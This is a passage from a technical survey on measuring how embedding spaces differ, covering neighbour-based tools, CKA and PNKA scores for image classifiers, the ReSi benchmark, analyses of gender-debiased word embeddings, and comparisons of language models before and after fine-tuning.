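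The other two measures, calculated separately for each space, are how far away an object's neighbours are and how many objects lie within a typical neighbour's distance. Coloured charts show how each measure is distributed over all objects, and the user can click on part of a chart to see the objects in it. In a network of 5,402 authors of visualization papers, embedded by two methods, the charts showed that authors with at most two of their 15 neighbours in common between the two embeddings had published very little.

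*Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022) describes a tool that can compare more than two spaces. The tool scores each object by the share of its k nearest neighbours that change (k = 100 by default) and displays the objects on an animated map. Lines trace each object's path from one space to the next, and thicker lines mark objects that lose more neighbours.

The MIT interviews found distrust of such pictures, which the map can also help with. One expert used the tool to load five maps of the same 1,500 mammogram images. The maps differed only in the mapping method's random start. An image labelled as a lesion was among the normal tissue in four of the five maps, so the expert concluded that the label was probably wrong. A single map would probably not have revealed this. Sivaraman and colleagues tested the tool with only three experts and didn't compare it with another tool, so it isn't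 clear how much it improves on simpler methods.

Emblaze also looks for groups of objects that change in the same way, which can be hard to see in a list of individual scores. If 80 words move together and stay one another's nearest neighbours, each keeps 79 of its 100 neighbours and seems fairly stable, but all 80 lose and gain much the same neighbours from outside the group. The tool compares these gains and losses for every pair of objects, clusters the objects that match, and suggests the clusters to the user. This may not work for a tight group of several hundred words, because all of a word's 100 nearest neighbours may belong to the group, leaving no gains or losses to compare.

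## Image classifiers trained from different random seeds

An image classifier processes a picture through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous one into a new list, or vector, and the last layer outputs a score for every class, such as "cat" or "truck". Most comparisons use the vectors that enter this last layer. A classifier computes every image's vector from its pixels with the same weights, whereas word2vec stores a separate vector for each word. Rarely updated vectors therefore can't explain any instability in classifiers.

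Two classifiers that differ only in their seed look nearly identical by CKA, and there is good evidence that the score reflects real structure. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of ten layers each on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another network, which should be the one in the same position. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with CKA, but only 15.1% of the time with the best version of canonical correlation analysis.

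They also found that two such networks share about ten directions just before the last layer, the same as the number of classes. A CKA above 0.9 may therefore mean little more than that both networks separate the same ten classes, and it doesn't establish whether they treat each image the same way. CKA also tends to be higher for wider networks.

### Scoring one image at a time

PNKA, or pointwise normalized kernel alignment, gives each image its own score. Kolling and colleagues begin by subtracting the average vector from each space. They then take the dot product of an image's vector with the vectors of all N images in the set, including itself. If the vectors are y in one network and z in the other, image i gets two lists:

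aᵢ = (yᵢ · y₁, yᵢ · y₂, …, yᵢ · y_N)

bᵢ = (zᵢ · z₁, zᵢ · z₂, …, zᵢ · z_N)

Its score is the cosine between them:

PNKA(i) = (aᵢ · bᵢ) / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖)

Like CKA, the score is unaffected by rotations and overall scaling, and the two networks' embeddings can have different numbers of dimensions. Second-order cosine similarity works in much the same way, but uses only the nearest neighbours.

Suppose a set has three images, and the first image's lists are (1, 0.8, 0.1) and (1, 0.1, 0.8). These numbers are simplified, because after centring a real list adds up to zero. The first image's similarities to the other two are swapped between the lists, but the score is still 1.16 / 1.65 = 0.70. Most of that comes from the 1 at the front of each list, which is the image's similarity to itself. Without it, the score is 0.16 / 0.65 = 0.25.

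The self-similarity matters much less in a large set. In a simplified version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the 1,000 images of each class would share one unit vector, and the ten class vectors would be equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/9 between any two. An image's list of similarities would then contain 1,000 ones and 9,000 entries of −1/9. Its squared length would be about 1,111, of which the image's similarity to itself contributes 1.

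The same tidy set gives a feeling for the scale. Here one network puts an image exactly in its class, and the other puts it some of the way towards another class:

| Position in the second network | PNKA |
|---|---|
| In the same class | 1 |
| A quarter of the way to another class | 0.95 |
| Halfway | 0.67 |
| In the other class | −0.11 |

A score of 0.85 corresponds to a little over a third of the way.

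The example also shows that an image's PNKA can stay close to 1 even when its ten nearest neighbours are entirely different in the two networks. This can happen if all the images of a class are embedded at almost the same point, because tiny differences then decide which ten are nearest. Real classes are more spread out, but a score that uses all 10,000 images will still depend heavily on how the classes are arranged.

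### How the average relates to CKA

CKA is the cosine between two whole tables of similarities, and PNKA is the cosine between two matching rows. If A and B are the tables, then

CKA = Σᵢ wᵢ PNKA(i), where wᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

CKA is therefore a weighted sum of the PNKA scores, with more weight on images that have long lists, typically those far from the centre of the space. The weights add up to 1 if the lists have the same relative lengths in both networks, and to slightly less otherwise. In practice the weighting made little difference. Kolling and colleagues compared CKA with the plain average of PNKA for three types of network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

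| Images | Network | Average accuracy | CKA | Average PNKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3 | 94.9% | 0.916 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.5% | 0.895 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100 | Inception-v3 | 78.8% | 0.798 | 0.792 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.3% | 0.741 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 73.0% | 0.658 | 0.668 |

Similarity falls as accuracy falls in every row, though six rows are too few to establish a rule, and the number of classes changes too. CKA between seeds is above 0.9 for networks that classify nearly all their images correctly, but clearly not for image classifiers in general.

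### Which images differ

Even in the top row, about 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85. Images with higher PNKA also kept more of their nearest neighbours. This held for all three types of network, for both collections and for neighbour lists of up to a fifth of the test set. The direct cosine between an image's two vectors showed no such trend. Since PNKA and neighbour overlap both compare an image's position relative to other images, their agreement is mainly a check that PNKA works as intended.

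Kolling and colleagues trained six ResNet-18 networks in three pairs, and counted the networks as agreeing on an image only if all six gave it the same label. Low scores were concentrated among the images on which the networks disagreed, and among those that at least one network got wrong. These two results overlap, because when networks give an image different labels, at least one of them must be wrong. The charts scale each group of images separately, so they show how scores are spread within the agreed and disputed groups, but not how likely an image with a given score is to be disputed.

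### Correlation and cause

It is tempting to conclude that the networks disagree about an image *because* they represent it differently. Within a single network, something like this is true. The last layer computes a score for each class c from the image's vector x,

score(c) = w_c · x + b_c

and the highest score wins. If x moves far enough, the prediction changes. Two networks, however, also have different weights w and b, so the boundaries between classes may have moved along with the image.

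The difficulty of an image could cause both effects. A blurry photo of a cat that might be a dog will probably end up between the two classes. Small differences in training then shift it one way or the other, which lowers its PNKA and flips its label. To test whether PNKA adds anything, one could compare images on which both networks are equally unsure. If those with lower PNKA still got different labels more often, PNKA would carry information beyond difficulty. Kolling and colleagues didn't run this test.

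Two networks can match in accuracy and still differ in their predictions and internal vectors, so equal accuracy isn't evidence of equal representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) put pairs of networks with different training histories through the same final phase of training. In 16 of 20 pairs, performance came to match by the study's criterion, but at that point the networks still disagreed on 3.06% of predictions and their internal vectors were still clearly different. At the end of the phase, networks with the two histories averaged 98.6% and 98.5% accuracy and disagreed on 2.74% of predictions. If these figures refer to the same images, disagreement could have been at most 2.9%, the sum of the two error rates, so the networks were making mostly different mistakes. The results don't show whether the differences in internal vectors caused the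 differences in predictions or the reverse.

To test whether altering an image lowers its score, Kolling and colleagues altered 10% of the test images by blurring them, warping them or making small calculated changes to the pixels that fool a classifier. All three kinds of altered image scored lower than the untouched ones, and the result held when they altered other shares of the test set.

The researchers take this as evidence that networks agree on images like those they trained on and diverge on unusual ones. The blurred and warped images fit that explanation, but they are also harder to recognise. The fooling images are weaker evidence, because the researchers designed them to fool one of the two networks being compared. The attack pushed that network's accuracy to about zero, so it is unsurprising that the two networks' vectors for these images diverged. None of this shows that the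 710 low-scoring images in the ordinary test set are unusual in the same way.

In another experiment, they removed one of the 512 numbers in a ResNet-18's vectors and compared the shortened vectors with the full ones, which avoids seed noise. For most of the 512 numbers, the images most affected by the removal came largely from one or two classes. For each class, they then trained a new classifier on only the 50 numbers most closely tied to that class. The classifier trained on the "cat" numbers recognised 98% of cats, compared with roughly 80% for one trained on 50 random numbers. But it recognised only 64% of dogs and frogs, compared with about 90% or more for the random numbers, so part of the gain on cats may come from labelling more animals as cats. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling et al., 2025), a revised version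 of the work, focuses on another deliberate change, removing stereotypes from word embeddings.

### Testing the measures on known differences

PNKA is one of dozens of measures, and most of the others have had little systematic testing. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, built a benchmark that checks whether a measure detects differences that ought to be there. It covers 24 global measures, 14 types of network and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. There are six tests:

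- **Accuracy:** among ten networks that differ only in seed, less similar pairs should differ more in accuracy.
- **Outputs:** among the same ten, less similar pairs should differ more in their predictions for individual inputs.
- **Random labels:** some networks learn from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones. Networks that had the same share of random labels should resemble each other most.
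- **Shortcuts:** the training data contain an artificial clue to the label, which is more reliable for some groups of networks than for others. Again, networks from the same group should be most alike.
- **Augmentation:** the groups differ in how much the researchers altered the training data, a common way to make networks more robust.
- **Layers:** within one network, layers that are close together should be more similar than layers that are far apart.

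The table shows the results of four familiar measures for ResNet-18 on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The accuracy, outputs and layers rows give rank correlations. The other rows give the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups.

| Test | CKA | Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | Procrustes | RSA |
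|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Outputs | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Random labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Layers | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

No measure ranks best for every kind of model. Across all the image tests, networks and datasets, neighbour overlap ranked best and CKA came eighth. CKA came first for language models but eleventh for graphs, behind several measures based on neighbours. How the vectors are prepared can also greatly affect the results. Two versions of Procrustes alignment differ only in whether they rescale each space to a standard size, yet on the random-labels test with the language model BERT, the version that rescales scored 0.49 and the other scored 0.86.

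The first two tests vary only the seed, and the measures do worst on them. In this example, none of the 24 measures had a correlation above 0.36 with differences in accuracy or above 0.45 with differences in outputs. This is compatible with the strong link between PNKA and disagreement, because Kolling and colleagues looked at which *images* a set of networks disagrees on, while ReSi concerns which *pairs of networks* disagree more than others. Ten networks trained in the same way probably all differ by similar amounts, so a global score has little to detect.

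ReSi does not include PNKA or any other per-object score, so its ranking is only an indirect guide for finding individual images. ReSi tests only the last hidden layer, and its group-based tests assume that networks trained in the same way develop similar internal representations. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the networks behaved as intended, but acknowledge that two networks can behave identically and still work differently internally.

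Newer measures have raised some of the scores. Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, treat a table of similarities as a random walk from image to image. If C is the centred table and J is a table in which every entry is 1/N, they define

P = J + αC

with α small enough that no entry is negative. Each row adds up to 1, so an entry of P can serve as the probability of stepping from one image to another. CKA gives the same value for P as for the original table, because it removes J by centring and ignores the factor α.

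Their "multi-scale" measure compares walks of t steps, which means replacing P by its t-th power. Since J² = J and JC = CJ = 0, that power works out as

Pᵗ = J + αᵗCᵗ

The multi-scale version of CKA is therefore ordinary CKA applied to Cᵗ, which puts even more weight on the directions in which the vectors vary most. Their other approach, alternating diffusion, compares whole networks instead of single layers. It multiplies the tables of several layers, so a high entry requires a chain of images that are close in successive layers.

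| Network | Test | Best of the 24 older measures | Best of the new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (text) | accuracy | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM2 (text) | accuracy | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| BERT (text) | outputs | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| SmolLM2 (text) | outputs | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-18 (images) | accuracy | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-101 (images) | accuracy | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| VGG-11 (images) | accuracy | 0.24 | 0.32 |
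| VGG-19 (images) | accuracy | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The improvement for SmolLM2's outputs is substantial, but the improvements for images are too small to mean much. Each correlation is computed from 45 pairs of networks, and even if those pairs were independent, the margin of error would be well over 0.2 in either direction. They aren't independent, because all 45 are drawn from the same ten networks. The best layers for the text models also varied from test to test, and a researcher without the benchmark's answers wouldn't know which to use. Khandaita and Gerken report mixed results on graphs and say that their measures, like the older ones, don't do well everywhere.

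### Scores that depend on the other images

Saha and colleagues object that an image's PNKA depends on which other images are in the set, and that the score compares only two networks at a time. An invented example shows how much the other images can matter. One photograph of a cat has similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two other cats in the first network, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the second. Its similarity to any truck is −0.5 in both networks. For simplicity, the example leaves out the image's similarity to itself and doesn't recentre the vectors when the set grows.

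| Trucks in the set | PNKA of the cat photograph |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.97 |

Every row uses the same photograph and networks. The networks give different results for which cat the photograph resembles, but they all distinguish it from a truck, and each extra truck gives that shared result more weight.

The score's dependence on the other images may be acceptable to someone auditing one fixed test set, because those images are part of what they want to compare. It is a problem for anyone who wants to call an image stable in general or compare scores from two studies. Neighbour overlap has the same weakness, as the experiment with scientific papers showed when the pool of candidates grew.

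The alternative that Saha and colleagues propose is barycentric alignment, which repeatedly rotates each network's space towards the average of all the spaces. If T_p is the rotation fitted for network p, and y_pj is that network's vector for a new image j, the image's score is

S_j = average over p ≠ q of cos(y_pjT_p, y_qjT_q)

No other test image appears in the formula. The method has a long history in statistics, where it is known as generalized Procrustes analysis. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) also uses it to compare networks image by image, and notes that a leftover distance for each item is a classical by-product of the procedure.

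### How well the shared space works

Saha and colleagues fitted the rotations on 45,000 photographs from ImageNet. In their test on 5,000 others, the share of images whose nearest vector in another network belonged to the same image depended on how varied the networks were:

| Networks in the shared space | Correct image is nearest |
|---|---|
| 21 supervised networks from several families | 64–87% |
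| 4 vision transformers | 72–91% |
| 5 self-supervised networks | 96–99% |
| 4 VGG networks | 98–99% |
| 5 ResNets | 99% or more |

Each range runs from the worst network to the best, and chance is 0.02%. These figures are high, but finding the right image is easier than it sounds because its vector only has to be closer than 4,999 others, most of which come from images of something quite different. In the mixed group of 21, the average correlation between matching coordinates was only about 0.35 to 0.53, so the vectors still differ considerably after the rotation.

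The networks in these groups differ in design, size or training method as well as seed. No run changes only the seed, so we can't tell how much of an image's low score is ordinary seed noise. The ranking of images does seem to result from training, because images that networks in one family disagreed on tended to produce disagreement in other families too. Scores from untrained networks were also largely unrelated to those from trained ones.

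Images with high scores are mostly clear, typical examples of their class, while those with low scores tend to be cluttered, ambiguous or odd. Saha and colleagues confirmed the pattern with two measures of difficulty. Scores were higher for images close to the average of their category and for images that more networks labeled the same way, whether or not that label was correct. The second result resembles the link between PNKA and disagreement and is just as hard to interpret causally.

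The link with typical images may partly reflect the fitting procedure. A single rotation is fitted to 45,000 images, so it will tend to match the centres of large groups better than the details within them. An image near the centre of its category will therefore tend to score higher, even if the networks don't agree on finer details. The researchers found a similar pattern in language models, where more predictable sentences had higher scores, although the partial correlation was only 0.19.

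Saha and colleagues compared the images' scores with data on how easily people remember, name and recognise photographs of objects, and found no significant relationship with any of the three. These tests give no reason to use the score as a measure of how hard an image is for humans, although the low-scoring images may look confusing to people.

### The return of the rotation

With barycentric alignment, an image's score doesn't depend on the other test images, but it still depends on the images used to fit the rotations. Saha and colleagues tested this with the bird photographs in ImageNet. When they fitted the rotations on birds alone, the birds' scores correlated highly with those from the full fit. When they left all birds out of the fit, the scores were largely uncorrelated with the originals. The same happened with animals as a whole. A low score for an unfamiliar kind of image may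 therefore mean only that the fitting set contained no similar images, which is a problem for a tool meant to find inputs that networks treat differently.

The method also brings back the assumption that a rotation accounts for most of the difference between two spaces, which PNKA and neighbour overlap don't need. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) describes a shared space for five models and finds that it is useful only where the models have converged, which in that study was the final layer. The space therefore leaves out all the earlier layers.

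Convergence can fail even in the final layer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes training ResNet-18 repeatedly on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final vectors. The resulting networks performed similarly but arranged the classes in different orders. Trucks were between automobiles and ships in one network but between automobiles and horses in another, so no rotation or reflection can turn one order into the other.

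This failure is especially likely in two dimensions, because ten classes in a plane can't all be equally far apart, so training has to put some of them next to each other. In nine or more dimensions, they can all be equally far apart, and then no class has closer neighbors that could differ between runs. Ordinary classifiers have hundreds of dimensions, which probably helps explain why the rotations work as well as they do. With hundreds of classes, some closely related, the arrangement may again vary between training runs.

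If it does, every truck will get a low score after alignment, even if no single photograph is unusual. PNKA would also fall, because each truck's similarities to the ships and horses have changed. A short list of nearest neighbours might hardly change, since most of a truck's neighbours are other trucks. An image that scores low after alignment but keeps its ten nearest neighbours has therefore probably moved with its whole class.

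## Word embeddings altered to remove gender stereotypes

Someone who edits an embedding on purpose knows which words ought to change and which ought to stay as they were, so per-object scores can help check the edit. The best-known edits try to remove gender stereotypes. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues found many such stereotypes in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, including the analogy in the title. They measured a word's bias by its projection on a "gender direction", the difference between the vectors for *he* and *she*:

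bias(w) = w · (he − she)

Hard debiasing sets the projection on a gender direction to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. *Nurse* is then equally close to *he* and *she*, while words such as *mother* and *queen* are exempt.

### Two methods and their aims

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, point out that hard debiasing relies on a classifier to decide which words are neutral, so the classifier's mistakes carry over. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, trains new GloVe vectors from scratch and reserves one coordinate of each vector for gender. Training minimises

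J = J_GloVe + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_GloVe is GloVe's usual objective. J_D decreases as lists of male and female words move apart in the coordinate reserved for gender. J_E penalises any projection of neutral words' other coordinates onto a gender direction. A user who wants no gender information can drop the gender coordinate.

Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, edit vectors that have already been trained. Their method, GP-GloVe, uses lists of 223 feminine words, 223 masculine words, 1,031 neutral words and 166 stereotyped professions. An autoencoder turns each GloVe vector into a new one from which it can rebuild the original. Three other terms in the training objective keep feminine words feminine, keep masculine words masculine, and penalise gender in the neutral and stereotyped words. Each of these terms has a weight of 0.0001,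 compared with 1 for rebuilding the original vector. Kaneko and Bollegala also applied the method to GN-GloVe's vectors, which gives GP-GN-GloVe.

### The SemBias test

Both teams tested their methods on SemBias, a set of 440 questions that Zhao and colleagues built. Each question has four word pairs. One is gendered by definition (*waiter*–*waitress*), one is a stereotype (*doctor*–*nurse*), and two are neutral (*dog*–*cat*, *cup*–*lid*). The embedding's answer is the pair (a, b) with the highest value of

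cos(a − b, he − she)

A debiased embedding should pick the gender-defining pair. The questions combine 22 gender-defining pairs with 20 stereotyped ones. Two of the 22 were not among the words used to train GN-GloVe, and the 40 questions with those pairs serve as a held-out test. These are the percentages that Kaneko and Bollegala report:

| Embedding | Gender-defining pair chosen | Stereotyped pair chosen | Neutral pair chosen | Gender-defining pair chosen, held-out questions |
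|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 57.5 |
| GloVe after a plain autoencoder | 82.7 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 62.5 |
| GP-GloVe | 84.3 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 65.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 75.0 |
| GP-GN-GloVe | 98.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 82.5 |

Much of GN-GloVe's high score comes from pairs it was trained on. The percentages correspond to 430 correct answers out of 440, made up of all 400 questions on those pairs and 30 of the 40 held-out questions. GloVe answered 23 of the held-out questions correctly, so GN-GloVe does better on them, but they involve only two gender-defining pairs.

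GP-GloVe's gain is small, and little of it seems to come from debiasing. GloVe chose the stereotyped pair 48 times and GP-GloVe 35 times, but the plain autoencoder, which has no gender terms, chose it 36 times.

An embedding can also improve on SemBias without losing any stereotypes, because the answer is simply the word pair with the highest cosine with the gender direction. Suppose *doctor*–*nurse* has a cosine of 0.40 and *waiter*–*waitress* has 0.35, so the answer is wrongly *doctor*–*nurse*. Raising *waiter*–*waitress* to 0.60 corrects the answer but leaves *doctor*–*nurse* as stereotyped as before.

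### The words that changed most

Kolling and colleagues used PNKA to compare each SemBias word in GloVe with the same word in the three debiased embeddings. PNKA scores a word by how closely its similarities to all the other words match between two spaces. If the debiasing methods worked as the researchers expected, the stereotyped words would have the lowest scores and the gender-defining words would hardly change.

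They found that the gender-defining words changed most in all three embeddings. In GP-GloVe, almost every word kept a high score, which fits its small gain on SemBias. GN-GloVe and GP-GN-GloVe changed a subset of the words considerably. Direct cosines would not have shown this pattern, because they were mostly between 0 and 0.5 for all three groups of words, as expected when the axes of two spaces don't match.

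The comparison has no baseline for noise. GN-GloVe is a new training run, so some of its differences from GloVe would also appear between two ordinary GloVe runs. There is no obvious reason why seed noise would affect *waitress* more than *nurse*, but a second GloVe run would have shown whether it does. For GP-GloVe, the plain autoencoder would be the natural baseline.

### The amount and the direction of a change

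A low PNKA score means that a word's relations to other words have changed, but it doesn't indicate whether the word has become more or less gendered. In this invented example, each word's vector has one coordinate for topic and one for gender. The word being compared starts at (1, 0.36), and the other words are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). As in the earlier examples, the calculation leaves out the word's similarity to itself.

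| Edit | New vector | PNKA |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all gender information | (1, 0) | 0.94 |
| More than double it | (1, 0.84) | 0.94 |

The two edits have opposite effects on gender but get the same score. Neighbour overlap has the same limitation, since it counts lost neighbours regardless of what they have in common.

A high PNKA score for a stereotyped word does not by itself show that debiasing failed, because the word can lose its whole projection on the gender direction and still score close to 1. For example, if a vector of length 1 has a projection of 0.2 on the gender direction, removing that projection leaves a cosine of √(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.98 between the old and new vectors. PNKA would also be about 0.98 if the vocabulary were spread evenly in all directions.

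To find the direction of the change, Kolling and colleagues measured the size of each word's projection on the gender direction in each embedding,

p(w) = |w · (he − she)|

and calculated its percentage change from GloVe. In GN-GloVe and GP-GN-GloVe, the main effect was an increase for gender-defining words, not a decrease for stereotyped ones. The words with the lowest PNKA scores had changed most in gender information. The researchers conclude that these two methods did better on SemBias because they strengthened the gender information in words like *waiter* and *waitress*.

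This explanation fits GN-GloVe's design, since J_D pushes male and female words apart. GP-GN-GloVe adds little independent support because it starts from GN-GloVe's vectors.

The measurement has two weaknesses. The vectors for *he* and *she* come from the embedding under test, and training may have moved them apart too. That would lengthen the difference vector and could inflate the projections, but it wouldn't alone explain why gender-defining words gained so much more than stereotyped ones. Percentages also exaggerate increases from small starting values. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as 200%, while a larger rise from 0.30 to 0.45 counts as 50%.

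### Stereotypes that remain among the neighbours

Even a projection of exactly zero leaves much of the stereotype in place, as Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed for hard debiasing and GN-GloVe. The reason is geometric. If g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from two words x and y changes their dot product to

x′ · y′ = x · y − (x · g)(y · g)

Suppose *nurse* and *receptionist* have vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.60, and a projection of 0.2 each on the female side of the gender direction. Removing those projections lowers their dot product to 0.56, and dividing by the shorter vectors' lengths gives a cosine of 0.58. *Nurse* is then no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

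Gonen and Goldberg measured a word's bias by looking at its neighbours. They labelled words as male or female by their projection onto the gender direction before debiasing, then calculated the share of each label among a word's k nearest neighbours after debiasing. Neighbour overlap can't replace this measure, because if half of a word's neighbours were replaced by others with the same labels, its overlap would fall to 0.5 but its share of female neighbours would stay the same.

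They calculated the correlation between the neighbour-based measure and a word's original projection. They also took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, excluding words gendered by definition, and clustered them into two groups without using the labels. Finally, they trained a classifier on the labels of 1,000 words and had it predict those of 4,000 others. For hard debiasing, "before" means the original word2vec vectors; for GN-GloVe, it means ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

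| Test | Hard debiasing, before | Hard debiasing, after | GN-GloVe, before | GN-GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the right cluster | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Labels predicted correctly | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with original bias, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with original bias, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

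Random guessing would score about 50% in the first two rows, so most of the information that separates the words is still there. Female names also remained associated with family and the arts, and male names with careers, mathematics and science. All six tests of these associations were statistically significant, although one only narrowly (p = 0.047).

These tests show that the old labels can be recovered, not that the stereotypes are as strong as before. If every word's share of male neighbours moved halfway towards the average, the correlation wouldn't change. A classifier can also separate two groups accurately when the gap between them is small but consistent. The average change in the share of male or female neighbours would better measure how much bias was removed.

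### What the methods' designers could answer

Zhao and colleagues could reply that they meant to change *waiter* and *waitress*. The expectation that gender-defining words should stay as they were fits the aims of GP-GloVe better than those of GN-GloVe. They also have evidence that stereotypes weakened. The average projection of occupation words on the gender direction fell from 0.080 in GloVe to 0.052 in GN-GloVe, a drop of 35%. (Hard debiasing lowered it to 0.019.)

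Their strongest evidence comes from a practical task, working out which person a pronoun refers to. In one test sentence, a CEO gives a receptionist a raise, and the program has to link a pronoun to the CEO. The pronoun is *he* in one version and *she* in another. With GloVe, the program scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that didn't. GN-GloVe reduced the gap to 20.5 points, and dropping the gender coordinate reduced it to 16.1. Hard debiasing did about as well, at 15.7.

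GN-GloVe's gender coordinate complicates both criticisms. Zhao and colleagues show that *doctor* and *housekeeper* lean towards different genders in this coordinate, so it stores stereotypes as well as definitions. Kolling and colleagues compared full GN-GloVe vectors on SemBias, and Gonen and Goldberg don't specify whether they dropped the coordinate. If they kept it, some of the 96.5% accuracy may come from information that GN-GloVe stores there by design. Repeating both analyses without it would show how much gender information remains in the other coordinates. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020), which proposes a later method, tests GN-GloVe with and without the coordinate. However, words still clustered with 92.5% accuracy after hard debiasing, which has no reserved coordinate.

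Kaneko and Bollegala could argue that they intended a small change, because they wanted to preserve as much of GloVe as possible. When they gave the gender terms more weight, the autoencoder rebuilt the original vectors less accurately. They also report that the stereotyped words' cosines with the gender direction decreased, a change that PNKA could easily miss. The plain autoencoder's nearly identical count of stereotyped answers is harder for them to explain.

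Both teams could also object to the choice of words in the clustering test. The most female words included *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the most male *rookie* and *training_camp*. Some of the clustering probably reflects topics such as sport and clothing, and an embedding that no longer grouped words by such topics would be less useful. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program for screening job applications could use these topics as clues to gender, even if it never saw *he* or *she*. The classifier's success on unseen words makes that plausible, though they didn't test a hiring program. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) describes the research as inconsistent on whether bias in pretrained models carries over to the tasks built on them.

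### The 2025 version of the PNKA study

In the revised study, Kolling and the same co-authors extend the analysis to sentences and to tables of data about people. They again conclude that existing methods fail to remove bias from stereotyped words, and they find the same for stereotyped sentences.

For tabular data, the researchers compared two kinds of fairness constraint. Group fairness requires similar treatment of groups, such as men and women, and individual fairness requires similar treatment of similar people. Group constraints mainly changed the representations of a small group of people, while individual constraints changed nearly everyone's. An average score could not distinguish a large change for a few people from a small change for all of them.

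The researchers also report that PNKA scores reliably predict how models trained on the altered representations behave. The scores could therefore help an auditor choose whose results to check. To determine whether the change helped or harmed someone, the auditor would still have to compare the decisions about that person before and after it.

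## Language models before and after fine-tuning

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one vector for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small and 32 in Llama-2-7B. Each layer uses other tokens in the text to compute an addition to every vector, and the model predicts the next token from the vector that leaves the last layer. A word's vector therefore varies with the sentence and the layer.

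Researchers can see what fine-tuning changed by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and comparing their vectors for each token at the same layer. To score a whole text, they average the cosine similarities across tokens, average each model's token vectors before comparing them, or compare only the last token's vectors. The text doesn't have to resemble the fine-tuning data. Any text's vectors can change because every text passes through the changed weights, which isn't the case with a table of word vectors.

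### When vectors can be compared without alignment

Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so the embedding axes tend to keep their meaning. The cosine similarity between a token's old and new vectors is often above 0.95, which would be very unlikely if the axes were unrelated. Researchers can often skip the alignment that separately trained models need.

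A low cosine is harder to interpret, because long or aggressive training might have turned the whole space. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) deals with this by combining the cosine with CKA, which ignores rotation:

| Centred cosine | CKA | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | little has changed |
| low | high | the space has turned |
| low | low | the texts have moved relative to one another |

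*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares two fine-tuned versions of the same original model, one trained on clean data and one on data with deliberate errors, such as wrong labels. Both measures fell, mostly in the later layers, so the errors did more than rotate the space. To see how much CKA varies by chance, the researchers also compared models trained on clean data with different seeds. These had a CKA of at least 0.890, while the corresponding comparisons between clean and noisy training gave 0.11 to 0.42. The researchers call a low CKA definitive evidence of restructuring. This is slightly too strong because CKA also falls when some directions stretch more than others.

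A high cosine can also mislead, because the vectors in a language model often have a large part in common. Suppose each text's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 5 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two texts with unrelated individual parts then have a cosine of 25/26, or 0.96. If fine-tuning replaced a text's individual part with an unrelated one, the cosine between its old and new vectors would also be 0.96. Subtracting each model's average vector first, which gives the centred cosine, would lower this to 0.

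The two models must also receive exactly the same input. A chat model normally gets its text inside a template that marks the user's and assistant's turns, while the original model gets plain text. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, tested this mismatch on three pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The measure was the number of directions that account for 95% of the squared change across 200 prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mismatched comparison gave about 46 directions, averaged over the layers. When both models got the template, the number fell to 12. The mismatch roughly doubled the count for the other two pairs, so much of the apparent complexity of the change came from the formatting.

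### Stable vectors and changed features

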